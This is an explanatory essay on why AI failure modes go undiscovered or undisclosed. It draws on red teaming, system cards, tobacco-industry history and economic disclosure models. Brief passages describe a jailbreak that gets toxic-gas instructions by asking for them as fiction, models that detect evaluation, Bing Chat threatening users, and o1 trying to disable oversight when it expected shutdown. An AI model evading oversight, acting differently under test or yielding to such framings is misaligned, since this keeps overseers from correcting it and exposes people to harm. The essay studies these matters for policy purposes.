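# Who gains when AI failure modes go undiscovered or undisclosed

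## Failure modes, and who decides whether they are found

A failure mode of an AI system is a wrong, unsafe or unreliable behavior that recurs when someone recreates the conditions, unlike a single odd answer, which may be chance. Developers train a modern chatbot on enormous amounts of text rather than programming it rule by rule, so they cannot predict how it will respond to every request and have to test it. They choose how much to test and how much to tell others about the results. Testing costs money and a bad result can reduce sales, so the companies and people involved with an AI system do not all want the same flaws found.

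Suppose a customer asks a shoe shop's chatbot about returns, and it fluently describes a refund policy that the shop does not have. This is a common kind of unreliability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, listed false statements among the things that models of the time could not consistently avoid. Now suppose a general-purpose assistant refuses a plain request for instructions on making a toxic gas from cleaning products, but supplies them when the user asks for them as a scene in a short story. This flaw is dangerous to the user and anyone else in the building.

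### The path from flaw to public knowledge

The short-story flaw exists from the day training ends. Before the public knows about it, someone has to look for it, find it, write it down, report it to a person who can act, and publish it, and readers have to believe it. The developer controls nearly all of these steps, but no single party controls every one.

The developer is the company that trains the model. A vendor sells a product built on its own model or another company's. A deployer uses such a product on its customers, its staff or the public, as the shoe shop does. Evaluators and independent researchers both test models from outside, but only evaluators have the developer's agreement. The other parties are users, and governments, which both buy and regulate these systems.

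Before release, only the developer and the people it lets in can look for failures. The usual method is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A red teamer would present the gas question as fiction or a chemistry exercise, ask it in another language, or split it into ten innocent-sounding pieces. The developer sets the budget and the deadline for this work. After release, anyone with an account can try the same tricks, within terms of use that the developer wrote.

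Testing a model does not guarantee that its failures will be found. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that developers can fairly easily train a model to stop making openly harmful remarks about a group, while subtler biases remain in its language and associations, where they are harder to measure. According to Bommasani and colleagues, models can also often detect when they are being evaluated, so a test may understate the harm a model would do in ordinary use.

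The company largely decides what happens next to a finding. An engineer may write a report, open a ticket or mention it to a colleague. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), some of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind, proposed that developers keep records of all safety incidents, including near misses, in which no harm occurred. Public collections do not replace such records. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when the paper was written, but it covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. If a red team catches the short-story flaw before release, outsiders will probably never learn of it unless the developer tells them.

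The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Kolt and colleagues would also give different recipients different information: governments would learn how the developer trained the model, while other developers and independent experts would learn only about risks, harms and safeguards. Developers would receive information only if they also contributed some. By mid-2025, companies had promised governments less than this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic undertook to notify the US government if a model needed more than its second tier of safeguards, and Google DeepMind's policy was that it "aims to share information" with authorities about models that reach a critical capability and pose a material, unmitigated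 risk; each company set its own threshold.

Publication usually takes the form of a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and limits. The developer writes the card and chooses what goes in, though some of the contents are unflattering. OpenAI's card for its o1 model, quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, reported that the model tried to deactivate an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases when testers led it to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down. Bommasani and colleagues also cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers on what they made public. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for safeguards and 15% for the effects of models once people use them.

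Sometimes the public finds a failure mode first. Soon after Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a browsing assistant, in February 2023, users found that it occasionally took on aggressive personas and threatened them. Microsoft patched the product but, Casper and colleagues write, never published a report on the incident, so researchers could not learn which technical and institutional choices had led to the behaviour.

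Citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms, as Bommasani and colleagues observe. But publishing a finding does not settle whether it is right, because a researcher may have only twenty screenshots while the company disputing them holds the logs.

### Unknown for different reasons

A flaw is undiscovered when nobody has found it, and undisclosed when someone has found it but has not told the people it affects. Outsiders hear nothing about the flaw in either case, and neither term implies a motive.

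A flaw may go undiscovered even though the developer tested carefully, which is honest ignorance. A five-person vendor may have lacked the money to red-team someone else's model. A richer company may have had the money and seen warning signs but not bothered to look, which is neglect. Or someone may have decided against a test because of what it might find.

Known flaws can stay private because nobody reads the ticket, or because the people who know about them think they are trivial, worry that publishing something like the short-story trick would teach it to thousands of people, or deliberately conceal them. The forum essay *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that hazardous information is a legitimate reason to withhold research, and calls for better ways to tell such cases from unjustified hoarding.

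An incentive to conceal a failure is not evidence that anyone concealed it. Casper and colleagues attribute Microsoft's silence about Bing Chat to its public-relations interests. They may be right, but they infer the motive from the interest and cite no internal document. A company that considered the matter closed would also have stayed silent.

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues examined more than 7,800 AI-related filings on Form 8-K, which US public companies use to announce significant events. They found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and left out negative news. This pattern could reflect selective disclosure, but it could also mean that companies had mostly good news or had never looked for bad news.

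### What each party stands to gain or lose

An investigator can still use interests to decide where to look. The table lists the interests each party ordinarily has while a flaw stays unknown. These interests follow from the party's position and don't describe any particular company.

| Party | Gains while the flaw stays unknown | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sales, a release on time, no repair bill | The chance of an early fix; trust and lawsuits if the flaw surfaces |
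| Vendor | An easier sale | Protection against complaints about a fault it may not know it is selling |
| Deployer | No need to withdraw or replace a working tool | The chance to protect its customers and staff, and itself from blame |
| Evaluator | A contented client, and perhaps the next contract | Its reputation, if somebody else finds the flaw |
| Independent researcher | Very little | Credit or a reward for the discovery |
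| User | Undisturbed use of a handy product | The chance to avoid the harm or choose another product |
| Government | No pressure to act | The knowledge it needs to buy, regulate and enforce well |

Companies gain immediately when failure modes go undiscovered or undisclosed, while the losses mostly come later, if at all. Whether they benefit overall depends largely on how likely exposure is, and economists' models of disclosure make that calculation explicit. Independent researchers have the clearest interest in finding flaws, but they are also the ones with no agreed access to the model.

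### Four practices, and the tobacco companies

A firm that wants less known about its product can intervene at any point on the path. Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, sort the interventions into four categories:

- **Information generation:** influencing what research people do, and how.
- **Information visibility:** controlling who sees the results, inside the company as well as outside.
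- **Perceived credibility:** shaping how people interpret the evidence and whether they trust it.
- **Information acknowledgement:** avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk.

They drew the categories from the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals, and discuss policy remedies for each. They claim that AI developers *may* have incentives to preclude, conceal or distort information about risk, but they don't claim that any particular firm has done so.

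Tobacco provides examples of all four. By the 1950s the evidence against cigarettes was strong. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger.

The companies responded by funding more science. In 1954 the heads of the biggest US manufacturers and John W. Hill, who ran a public-relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill had convinced them that supporting science and using it to sow doubt would serve them better than shunning it. Some of the research they backed was sound. For instance, the industry promoted work on the real link between asbestos and lung cancer, which pointed to a cause other than cigarettes. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech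 Research* (2025) calls this "distraction science".

In a 1968 memo, Helmut Wakeham, research director at Philip Morris, alluded to a "gentleman's agreement" among the major tobacco firms to do no biological research in-house, according to SourceWatch's wiki page *Gentleman's Agreement*. But Wakeham was arguing that Philip Morris should do such research, and *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives* traces the industry's animal studies back to at least the 1960s. Philip Morris later ran many of its tests at institutes in Germany and Belgium.

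AI companies also have great influence over research on their own products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits corporate laboratories with 1,527 generative-AI papers between 2020 and March 2025, after adjusting for authorship, and 119,845 citations, about 78 per paper. Measured by total citations, they dominate safety and reliability research even more. This influence helps determine which questions get attention, but it does not show that the answers are slanted. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* similarly cautions that although researchers with industry support produce work that suits industry better across fields, they are not necessarily doing anything unethical.

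Controlling who saw the results was just as important to the cigarette makers. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote an internal memo on the damage the Surgeon General's coming report might do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats it as evidence that top executives already knew the dangers. *Nicotine and addiction* found from papers of the company and its parent that officials at both also wrote explicitly about nicotine addiction. Decades later R.J. Reynolds was closely involved in designing and running a study of second-hand smoke in 16 cities, but the publications never clearly disclosed its role, according to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*.

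In a 1969 document reproduced in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson was unusually frank about its purpose: "Doubt is our product." Companies also gained credibility by publishing under other people's names. British American Tobacco ghost-wrote two reports, dated 1983 and 1986, that the International Advertising Association published with a marketing professor as editor. The reports concluded that advertising bans had not significantly reduced smoking, and opponents of restrictions cited them at legislative hearings, as Davis showed in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* (2008).

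The nearest AI example in these sources is much milder. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 article urging a high standard of evidence for AI policy did not disclose the for-profit industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Two of the five also worked on the California report, Fei-Fei Li as a co-lead and Percy Liang as a senior adviser. Readers deserve to know about such ties, though the ties do not make the article's argument wrong.

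The tobacco companies acknowledged as little as they could. Bommasani and colleagues recount that the companies lobbied for the first US warning label, introduced in 1966, to be a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that companies also promoted voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing, partly to avoid binding rules, although a 1989 planning document for a UK firm shows that they knew the agreements did not work.

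Whistleblowers and litigants obtained company documents that proved what people had suspected. In 2006 a US court held cigarette manufacturers liable under the federal racketeering statute, and its *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* rests on findings of fact about what the defendants did. The order did not apply to Liggett, a defendant that sold the same product. The four largest companies had signed a settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general in 1998, which cost the industry an estimated $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

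### Where the comparison with tobacco is weak

Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco case to argue for transparency, but they say explicitly that they are not suggesting AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. Many AI developers have themselves called for transparency and have published safety frameworks with thresholds that are supposed to trigger action. Bommasani and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the developers' conduct will match what they have said.

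The state of the science also differs. Cigarette makers disputed a harm that good studies had already established. AI researchers have many possible flaws to look for, and Bommasani and colleagues call the methods of evaluation nascent and ad hoc, so a developer who says that the evidence is uncertain will often be telling the truth. Casper and colleagues warn that this uncertainty can become a reason not to regulate. They compare recent objections to AI regulation with the testimony of a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They propose first making rules that bring evidence to light, and only then making rules that depend on it, an approach that works whether the uncertainty is real or feigned.

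Flaws in AI can also surface much faster: researchers needed large studies of smokers to establish the link with lung cancer, whereas a user can stumble on a chatbot's flaw in an afternoon, and the developer can sometimes patch it within days. That makes long concealment harder, at least for flaws that show up in conversation. However, while a smoker can quit, Bommasani and colleagues point out that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's society-wide effects once its use is widespread. An unknown flaw may also harm people who have never used the system that contains it.

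## When it pays a firm to stay silent, or not to test

A firm profits from staying silent about its product's flaws only if buyers don't hold the silence against it. Economists have a well-known argument that rational buyers will always hold it against a firm they know has test results, so every firm except the one with the worst product does best to publish. When buyers can't be sure that a firm has results, some firms gain by staying silent, and a legal duty to publish can remove a firm's reason to test.

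### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Suppose many firms each sell one chatbot, and a chatbot's quality, x, is between 0 and 1. A chatbot with x = 0 has every flaw that buyers care about, and one with x = 1 has none. Quality is spread evenly over this range, so the average is 1/2. Each firm has tested its own chatbot and can prove the result. Buyers can't judge quality themselves, and they pay whatever they believe a chatbot is worth. For simplicity, firms have no costs, so a firm's profit equals the quality buyers believe its chatbot has.

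If all the firms stay silent, every chatbot sells for 1/2. A firm with a quality of 0.8 can publish its result and charge 0.8 instead, and every other firm above 1/2 has the same reason to publish. The chatbots still without published results then have an average quality of 1/4, so buyers will pay only 1/4 for them. This gives a firm with a quality of 0.4 a reason to publish too. After ten rounds of this process, which economists call unravelling, only firms with a quality below about 0.001 are still silent.

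Golding's (1982) working paper *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, written while he was a staff economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, sets out this version and proves that the market has no other equilibrium. Buyers pay silent firms a price based on the group's average quality. The best firm in any silent group is above that average, so it would earn more by disclosing its quality.

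If unravelling worked for AI, companies would gain nothing from concealment, and disclosure laws would be largely unnecessary. If a developer declined to publish its results on dangerous chemistry questions, its customers would assume the worst.

### Silence when some firms have not tested

Buyers often don't know how much a firm knows. Golding thought it implausible that even a used-car dealer knew everything about a car, and pointed out that a manufacturer could always claim never to have run a test. That claim is hard to disprove, whereas a firm that exaggerates its product's quality will usually be caught once buyers use the product.

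Let q be the share of firms that buyers believe have tested. The other firms know only that quality averages 1/2, and they have nothing to publish. A tested firm publishes if its result is above some cut-off, t, and otherwise stays silent. The silent group therefore contains all the untested firms, which are a share 1 − q of the market and have an average quality of 1/2, and the tested firms below the cut-off, which are a share qt of the market and have an average quality of t/2. Buyers pay the average quality of this mixed group for any silent product. This is the value of silence, m:

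m = ((1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2) / ((1 − q) + qt)

A firm exactly at the cut-off earns the same whether it publishes or not, so t must equal m. Solving the equation gives

t = m = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

If q = 0.75, t is 1/3. Out of 100 firms, the 25 untested ones have an average quality of 1/2. Of the 75 tested ones, 25 have results below 1/3, and their average is 1/6. The average of these 50 silent firms is 1/3, so that is what buyers pay. A firm that knows its chatbot has a quality of 0.1 can sell it for more than three times what it is worth.

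| Share of firms that have tested (q) | Cut-off and value of silence (t = m) | Firms hiding a bad result, as a share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% |

Concealment is most common when many firms, but not all, have tested. In this example it peaks when exactly three-quarters have. If almost no firms test, few have results to hide, even though buyers barely mark down a silent product. Silence looks bad when almost every firm tests, so unravelling leads nearly all of them to disclose.

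Buyers as a group break even. They pay 1/3 for products sold without a disclosed test result, and the average quality of those products is 1/3, so buyers who get the worst chatbots lose what other buyers gain. Among sellers, the firms that don't know their product's quality lose. Their untested products are worth 1/2 on average but sell for the same 1/3 as products with hidden bad results, which are worth 1/6 on average. In effect, concealment moves money from the 25 firms that didn't test, which lose 1/6 each, to the 25 firms hiding bad results, which gain 1/6 each.

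Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe the informed firms as riding "on the coattails" of the ignorant ones. The ignorant firms would like to prove that they have never tested, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that they can't, because a private auditor can't reliably establish that a company holds no information. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* traces the idea to models that Dye, Farrell, and Jung and Kwon published in the 1980s.

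### The risk of exposure

So far, nobody ever finds out what a silent firm knew. Now let outsiders reveal a concealed flaw with probability d, the chance of exposure. An exposed firm's product falls to its true value, x, and the firm also pays a penalty, L, which might be a fine, a lawsuit or lost custom. A silent firm then expects to earn (1 − d)m + d(x − L), whereas a firm that publishes earns x. Silence pays only if

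x < m − dL/(1 − d)

Suppose the chance of exposure is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.5. If buyers still value silence at 1/3, the cut-off falls from 0.33 to about 0.21. Firms with results between those two numbers now publish, but the firms with the worst products still hide their results, because they have the most to gain from silence. The chance of exposure would have to reach 0.4 to make silence unprofitable even for a firm with x = 0. If the chance were only 0.05, the cut-off would fall only to 0.31.

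This calculation slightly overstates the effect of exposure because it holds m fixed. If buyers understand that fewer bad firms are now hiding, they will think better of any silent product that nobody has exposed. With this adjustment, m rises to about 0.36 and the cut-off is about 0.24.

Some flaws will be more likely to be exposed than others in the same AI system. The short-story trick, for example, will be easier to discover than a fault that appears only after an AI agent has worked unattended for a week, or only in a language that few testers speak.

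### What a test is worth to the firm

A firm can also choose whether to test at all. In the worked example, with q = 0.75 and no risk of exposure, a firm that tests will publish any result above 1/3 and otherwise stay silent and collect 1/3. Its expected income is 5/9. A firm that does not test stays silent and gets 1/3. The test is therefore worth 5/9 − 1/3 = 2/9, or about 0.22, and the firm will run it if the test costs less than that.

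Now suppose the law requires firms to publish every result they have. A firm that tests gets x, which averages 1/2. A firm that does not test also gets 1/2, because buyers know that a law-abiding firm is silent only when it has no result. The value of the test therefore falls from 2/9 to zero, and no firm will test if testing costs anything.

The duty weakens the incentive to test in two ways. It stops a tested firm from hiding a bad result, which lowers its expected income from 5/9 to 1/2. It also removes buyers' suspicion that an untested firm is hiding a bad result, which raises that firm's expected income from 1/3 to 1/2. The second change is three times as large as the first, so in this example firms test under voluntary disclosure mostly because buyers suspect any firm that shows no result.

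Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached the same conclusion, which they called paradoxical: a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. In their model, testing is free. Without a duty to disclose, buyers assume that any seller would have taken a free test and treat silence as concealment, so sellers test and disclose. If sellers must disclose any results they have, a seller can skip the test and buyers will believe that it doesn't know its product's quality.

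Polinsky and Shavell confirmed that testing is worth more to firms when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, using a more general model in which firms face different testing costs and set their own prices. But they found that testing still has some value under mandatory disclosure, because a firm can change its price when it learns how good its product is.

Suppose buyers differ in how much they would value a flawless chatbot, with valuations spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each subtracts the harm they expect, 1 − x. The firm does best by charging x/2. A share x/2 of buyers then buy, so its profit is x²/4. A good result lets the firm charge more and sell to more people, while a bad result lowers the price on a smaller number of sales. If the firm tests and publishes, its expected profit is 1/12. If it doesn't test, buyers assume a quality of 1/2 and its profit is 1/16. The test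 therefore raises expected profit by a third, even though the firm must publish whatever it finds.

Repair is a more familiar reason to test. In the simple version, where profit equals believed quality, suppose a firm that finds a flaw can raise the product's quality to 1/2 at a cost of 0.05. Repair leaves it with 0.45, so it repairs any product that scores below 0.45. Its expected income is 0.60. A firm that never tested still gets 0.50, because it can't fix a flaw it hasn't found. Testing is therefore worth about 0.10 even under mandatory disclosure. Repair also weakens the motive for silence, because a firm with a bad result would rather have 0.45 from a repaired product than 1/3 from a concealed flaw.

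A penalty for concealment makes informed firms more honest, but it also discourages testing, because a firm that never tested has nothing to conceal. In the version without repair, suppose outsiders have a 0.2 chance of revealing a silent product's true quality, whether or not its maker had tested it. If buyers still value silence at 1/3, testing is worth about 0.18 to the firm. Adding the penalty of 0.5, which falls only on firms that knew their product's quality, reduces this to 0.15.

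### Too little testing, or too much

Mandatory disclosure discourages testing, but that makes it a mistake only if firms are not already testing too much.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, argued that sellers have a reason to acquire information when disclosure is voluntary. He distinguished information that can raise the value of a thing from foreknowledge, which only reveals what it is worth. A seller will pay even for foreknowledge, because good news brings a higher price. Shavell concluded that voluntary disclosure creates more incentive to acquire information than is socially desirable, and that sellers should have a duty to disclose. Buyers, however, may need the freedom to keep silent, because otherwise they would not acquire information that is useful to society.

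The worked example shows why this holds for sellers. Without repair, the chatbots have an average quality of 1/2 whether or not anyone tests them. A firm will pay 0.15 for a test that gains it 0.22, but the gain comes from other firms' customers, and the 0.15 is spent without improving any chatbot. With repair, testing creates an improvement worth 0.10 after paying for the repairs. Under a duty to disclose, testing is also worth exactly 0.10 to the firm, so it will test exactly when the benefit to society exceeds the cost. Without the duty, it would be willing to pay more for a test, to avoid looking like a firm with something to hide.

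Golding found the same tendency to test too much, and also that a market can settle with either all firms testing or none. In his model every firm faces the same cost of testing. A test is worth only 1/8 to a firm when no others test, because silence then carries no stigma, and 1/2 when all the others test, because a silent firm then looks terrible. Both outcomes are therefore possible if the cost is between 1/8 and 1/2. A market where three-quarters of firms test could persist only if a test cost exactly 2/9, and even then, if a few firms stopped testing, the rest would stop too. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms have different costs, so some can test while others do not.

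Two industries with the same technology could thus have opposite testing habits, and those habits would be weak evidence of how much anyone there cares about safety. Chatbot vendors, for example, might skip a test mainly because other vendors skip it.

In this part of Golding's paper, firms do nothing useful with their test results, and neither do buyers, who each purchase one product regardless. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers can use the results to avoid a product that is too risky for them, or to buy one they would otherwise have avoided. The information then has social value even if nobody repairs anything, and the firm usually captures only part of that value. With the straight-line demand in the pricing example above, the firm gains half as much as society does from testing under mandatory disclosure, so it will test too little.

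Voluntary disclosure can make up for this, because more firms test, and some of them discover and disclose that their products are safer than buyers thought. But bad results stay hidden. Either system can be better, and Polinsky and Shavell say they could not find a simple condition for telling which one is.

The disagreement with Shavell's earlier paper depends on what people do with a test result. If the result mostly moves sales from one firm to another, voluntary disclosure encourages wasteful testing. If it helps buyers make better decisions but the firm can't charge them for the full benefit, a duty to disclose may lead the firm to test too little.

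Governments could avoid the problem by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be mandatory if a government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do that. US rules, for example, required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and did not require tests of how long the cables last.

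Golding gives an example in which a testing requirement helps. Suppose firms can adopt a better production process, which raises average quality by 1/4 and costs 1/64. A test costs 13/64 and gives a conclusive answer three times in four. Without the requirement, no firm adopts the better process, because it would have to pay for a test to prove the improvement, and the two costs together exceed the expected rise in price. If the government makes every firm test, the better process pays for itself and society gains 1/32. But if the test cost slightly more, 1/4, the same requirement would leave society worse off by 1/64.

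### When the firm has to pay for harm

In the models so far, buyers bear the losses that a flaw causes. Liability law can shift some of those losses to the firm. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was.

Polinsky and Shavell find that a well-designed negligence rule changes almost nothing about disclosure. Under such a rule, courts set the standard of care at the level that minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. Firms meet the standard because this is cheaper than paying damages. They are then not liable for the accidents that still happen, so buyers bear the remaining risk and still want to know how large it is. Firms therefore have the same reasons to hide bad results as they would without the rule, and a duty to disclose has the same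 effect on testing.

This conclusion depends on when firms take care. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm decides how carefully to make a product before it learns how risky the product is, and they leave out negligence in failing to warn. But an AI developer can test a finished model and then choose whether to delay it. If courts would blame a developer for releasing a model after a bad test result, but excuse one that had never run the test, developers would have another reason not to test. If courts treated skipping the test as careless in itself, negligence law would instead give developers a reason to run it.

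Strict liability removes the firm's reason to stay silent. If buyers know that the firm will compensate them in full for every flaw, they will pay 1 for any chatbot, and the firm will then pay out 1 − x on a chatbot of quality x. A product with a quality of 0.1 sells for 1 and costs its maker 0.9 in compensation, which leaves 0.1. The firm earns the same whether or not it publishes the result, because buyers no longer care about it, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure become equivalent.

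A strictly liable firm still has some reason to test. In the worked example, it can save on compensation by repairing the flaw, which again makes testing worth about 0.10. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, it can also set a better price once it knows how much its product will cost in claims. A dangerous product becomes more expensive, so fewer people buy it, even if none of them knows why. The price therefore reflects bad results as well as good ones, whereas under voluntary disclosure without liability, firms don't tell buyers about bad results.

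Buyers who are fully compensated for harm stop being careful. Polinsky and Shavell's remedy is to let a firm refuse to pay a customer who was careless. Customers then need to know how to use the product safely, and the effort this takes reduces what they will pay for it. Unless they know whether the product is safe or dangerous, they will take too much care with a safe one and too little with a dangerous one. The firm therefore has a motive to publish even a bad result. A vendor liable for a chatbot's false refund promises would want the shoe shop to know that someone should check the chatbot's answers about refunds.

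### Whether buyers distrust silence

All of this assumes that buyers reason correctly about a firm that says nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in laboratory experiments. In a simple game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or on the sender's silence. Every sender had the information, so silence could not mean that a sender had nothing to disclose, and according to the unravelling argument the senders should have disclosed.

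In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, senders disclosed their information only when it was favourable. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what a sender had left out, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their mistakes. The players were also asked what they expected of each other. Senders who withheld more had different expectations of how receivers would respond, and senders' expectations were accurate on average. They stayed silent because they correctly judged that receivers would not be sceptical enough.

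Suppose, in the worked example, that every firm has tested and buyers know it. If all buyers were fully rational, silence would be worthless. But suppose half of them are naive and value any silent product at 1/2, while the other half correctly value it at the average of the silent group. If a firm's income from silence is the average of what these buyers would pay, the cut-off is 1/3, the same as when a quarter of the firms were untested. With both naive buyers and untested firms, the cut-off rises to 0.42.

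Golding argued that buyers' mistaken beliefs about how many firms have test results would not last, because buyers can count the products sold without disclosed results. If three-quarters of firms have tested but buyers think only half have, buyers will expect about 71% of products to come without results and find that only 56% do. They should then realise that more firms have tested than they thought, and become more suspicious of firms that disclose nothing.

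A business that buys thousands of components a year can learn in this way, but a shoe shop that buys one chatbot probably can't, and it may never discover that a wrong answer drove a customer away. Some AI buyers are less trusting than the receivers in a laboratory, and some have no procurement department.

Li, Peitz and Zhao model a firm whose product contains an ingredient that may be harmful. Some consumers know about the ingredient but not whether it is dangerous, and others have never heard of it. The firm can disclose everything, disclose nothing, or tell people only that the ingredient exists and may carry a health risk. Consumers who have never heard of the ingredient infer nothing from the firm's silence, because they don't know there is anything to disclose.

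The same could be true of AI. A buyer who doesn't know that a fictional framing can get round a chatbot's refusals won't notice that the vendor hasn't mentioned it. Even a vendor whose product tested well against this trick might hesitate to publish the result, since doing so would tell customers that the trick exists.

### How well the model fits AI

An AI system's quality x varies by subject. The same model can be excellent at refusing dangerous chemistry questions and bad at describing refund policies, and its developer can publish one result without the other. Buyers would have to judge the developer's silence on each subject separately, using a different q for each. If they believe only one firm in ten runs some unusual test, the table puts the value of silence at 0.49, which is almost what they would pay if they were sure the firm had never run it. A developer could therefore publish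 twelve good results and leave out the thirteenth with little effect on what buyers would pay.

The large developers' behaviour is broadly consistent with this. Customers know that these companies test their models, so if simple unravelling held, the companies would disclose nearly everything. Their scores in the 2024 transparency index fell far short of full disclosure. Some of the gap may reflect tests that nobody ran or information that the companies had good reason to withhold, so we can't infer from the scores how many bad results they were hiding.

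Sellers may also choose tests that reveal little. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study a seller who does not yet know an asset's quality and can choose what kind of test to buy. They conclude that pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such markets, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the pass standard. An AI vendor that announces it has "passed a safety evaluation" may have scored 0.4 or 0.9, depending on who set the pass mark.

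Even a full score may not convince buyers. The unravelling argument requires firms to prove their results, and Polinsky and Shavell suppose they could do this by having a reputable independent body confirm them. But an auditor who confirms that a chatbot refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests has not shown how it will respond to differently worded ones, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Suppose buyers give a published result only half its weight and assume an average product, with a score of 0.5, for the other half. A firm with a score of 0.8 can then charge only 0.65. Good firms gain less from publishing, so they have less reason to pay for tests. Golding noticed that if some facts about a product really are too technical to explain, a manufacturer with bad results can pretend that they are among them.

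A duty to disclose may discourage testing less for AI than in the worked example. In that example, a firm that has not tested its product knows nothing about it beyond the average. An AI developer has usually seen how its earlier models failed and may have a good idea of what a test would find. Polinsky and Shavell point out that when firms have such prior beliefs, buyers can infer something from the decision not to test, because firms that expect bad news are the least likely to test. An untested model would then sell for less than 1/2 even under mandatory disclosure, which restores part of the incentive to test.

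The duty also has to be enforceable. Polinsky and Shavell rely on the state's power to demand documents and compel testimony under oath, which lets it discover what a private auditor can't. That may work for a formal evaluation with stored logs, but it will work less well when an engineer just spends an afternoon trying prompts. A company that wanted no record of what it knew could do more of its testing that way.

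The case for testing relied heavily on repair, and AI developers often can't repair a flaw completely. A model trained to refuse the gas instructions in a short story may still supply them in a poem. In the example, a repair that cost 0.05 and raised the product's score to 1/2 made testing worth 0.10 under mandatory disclosure. If the same money raises the score only to 0.3, the firm will repair only products that score below 0.25, and the value of testing drops to 0.03. A developer that must disclose what it finds therefore has the least reason to look for flaws that nobody knows how to fix, although its customers might want to know about those most.

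Finally, the price of a chatbot does not reflect the interests of people who never chose it, such as a neighbour who breathes the toxic gas. Suppose a repair costs 0.15 and prevents harm worth 0.30, but buyers would have borne only 40% of that harm. They will pay just 0.12 more for the repaired product, so the firm loses money by fixing it, even if it publishes everything and buyers understand it all. Unravelling can't solve this, because it works only through what buyers are willing to pay. Strict liability could, if it covered people like the neighbour as well as customers, but victims would have to trace the harm to the model, and the firm would have to be able to pay.

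## How developers test their own models and report the results

In the economists' models, a firm buys a test, learns its product's quality and decides whether to publish the result. A developer testing its own AI model must first choose which failures to look for, how much effort to put into finding them, which version of the model to test and what score counts as a pass. It then decides whether the results should delay the release and what to put in the system card.

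People who want to launch a model can bias each of these decisions without lying. Suppose the choice of tests, the effort put into them, the version tested, the pass mark and the editing of the card each leave out one in five of the remaining flaws. Readers of the card would then learn of only about a third of the flaws, even though nobody set out to hide any.

### Why developers do their own testing

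Developers have good reasons to test in-house. The staff who trained a model know its data and have seen how its predecessors failed. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) criticize self-testing, but they accept that people learn to evaluate the most advanced models by building them, so most of the expertise is inside the companies. Staff can also test versions that customers never get, such as one trained without refusals, to see what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. And they can give a new version to a small number of real users and watch what happens.

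An outside laboratory might also be too slow to keep up with updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after adding the model to ChatGPT in May 2024, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A laboratory that needed two months to test each update would have spent ten months of that year on one model.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that details of a model's safeguards could help attackers evade them, and that details of how a company works could help its competitors. They think developers can address most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. If they are right, security is a better reason to limit what developers publish than to keep outside testers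 away.

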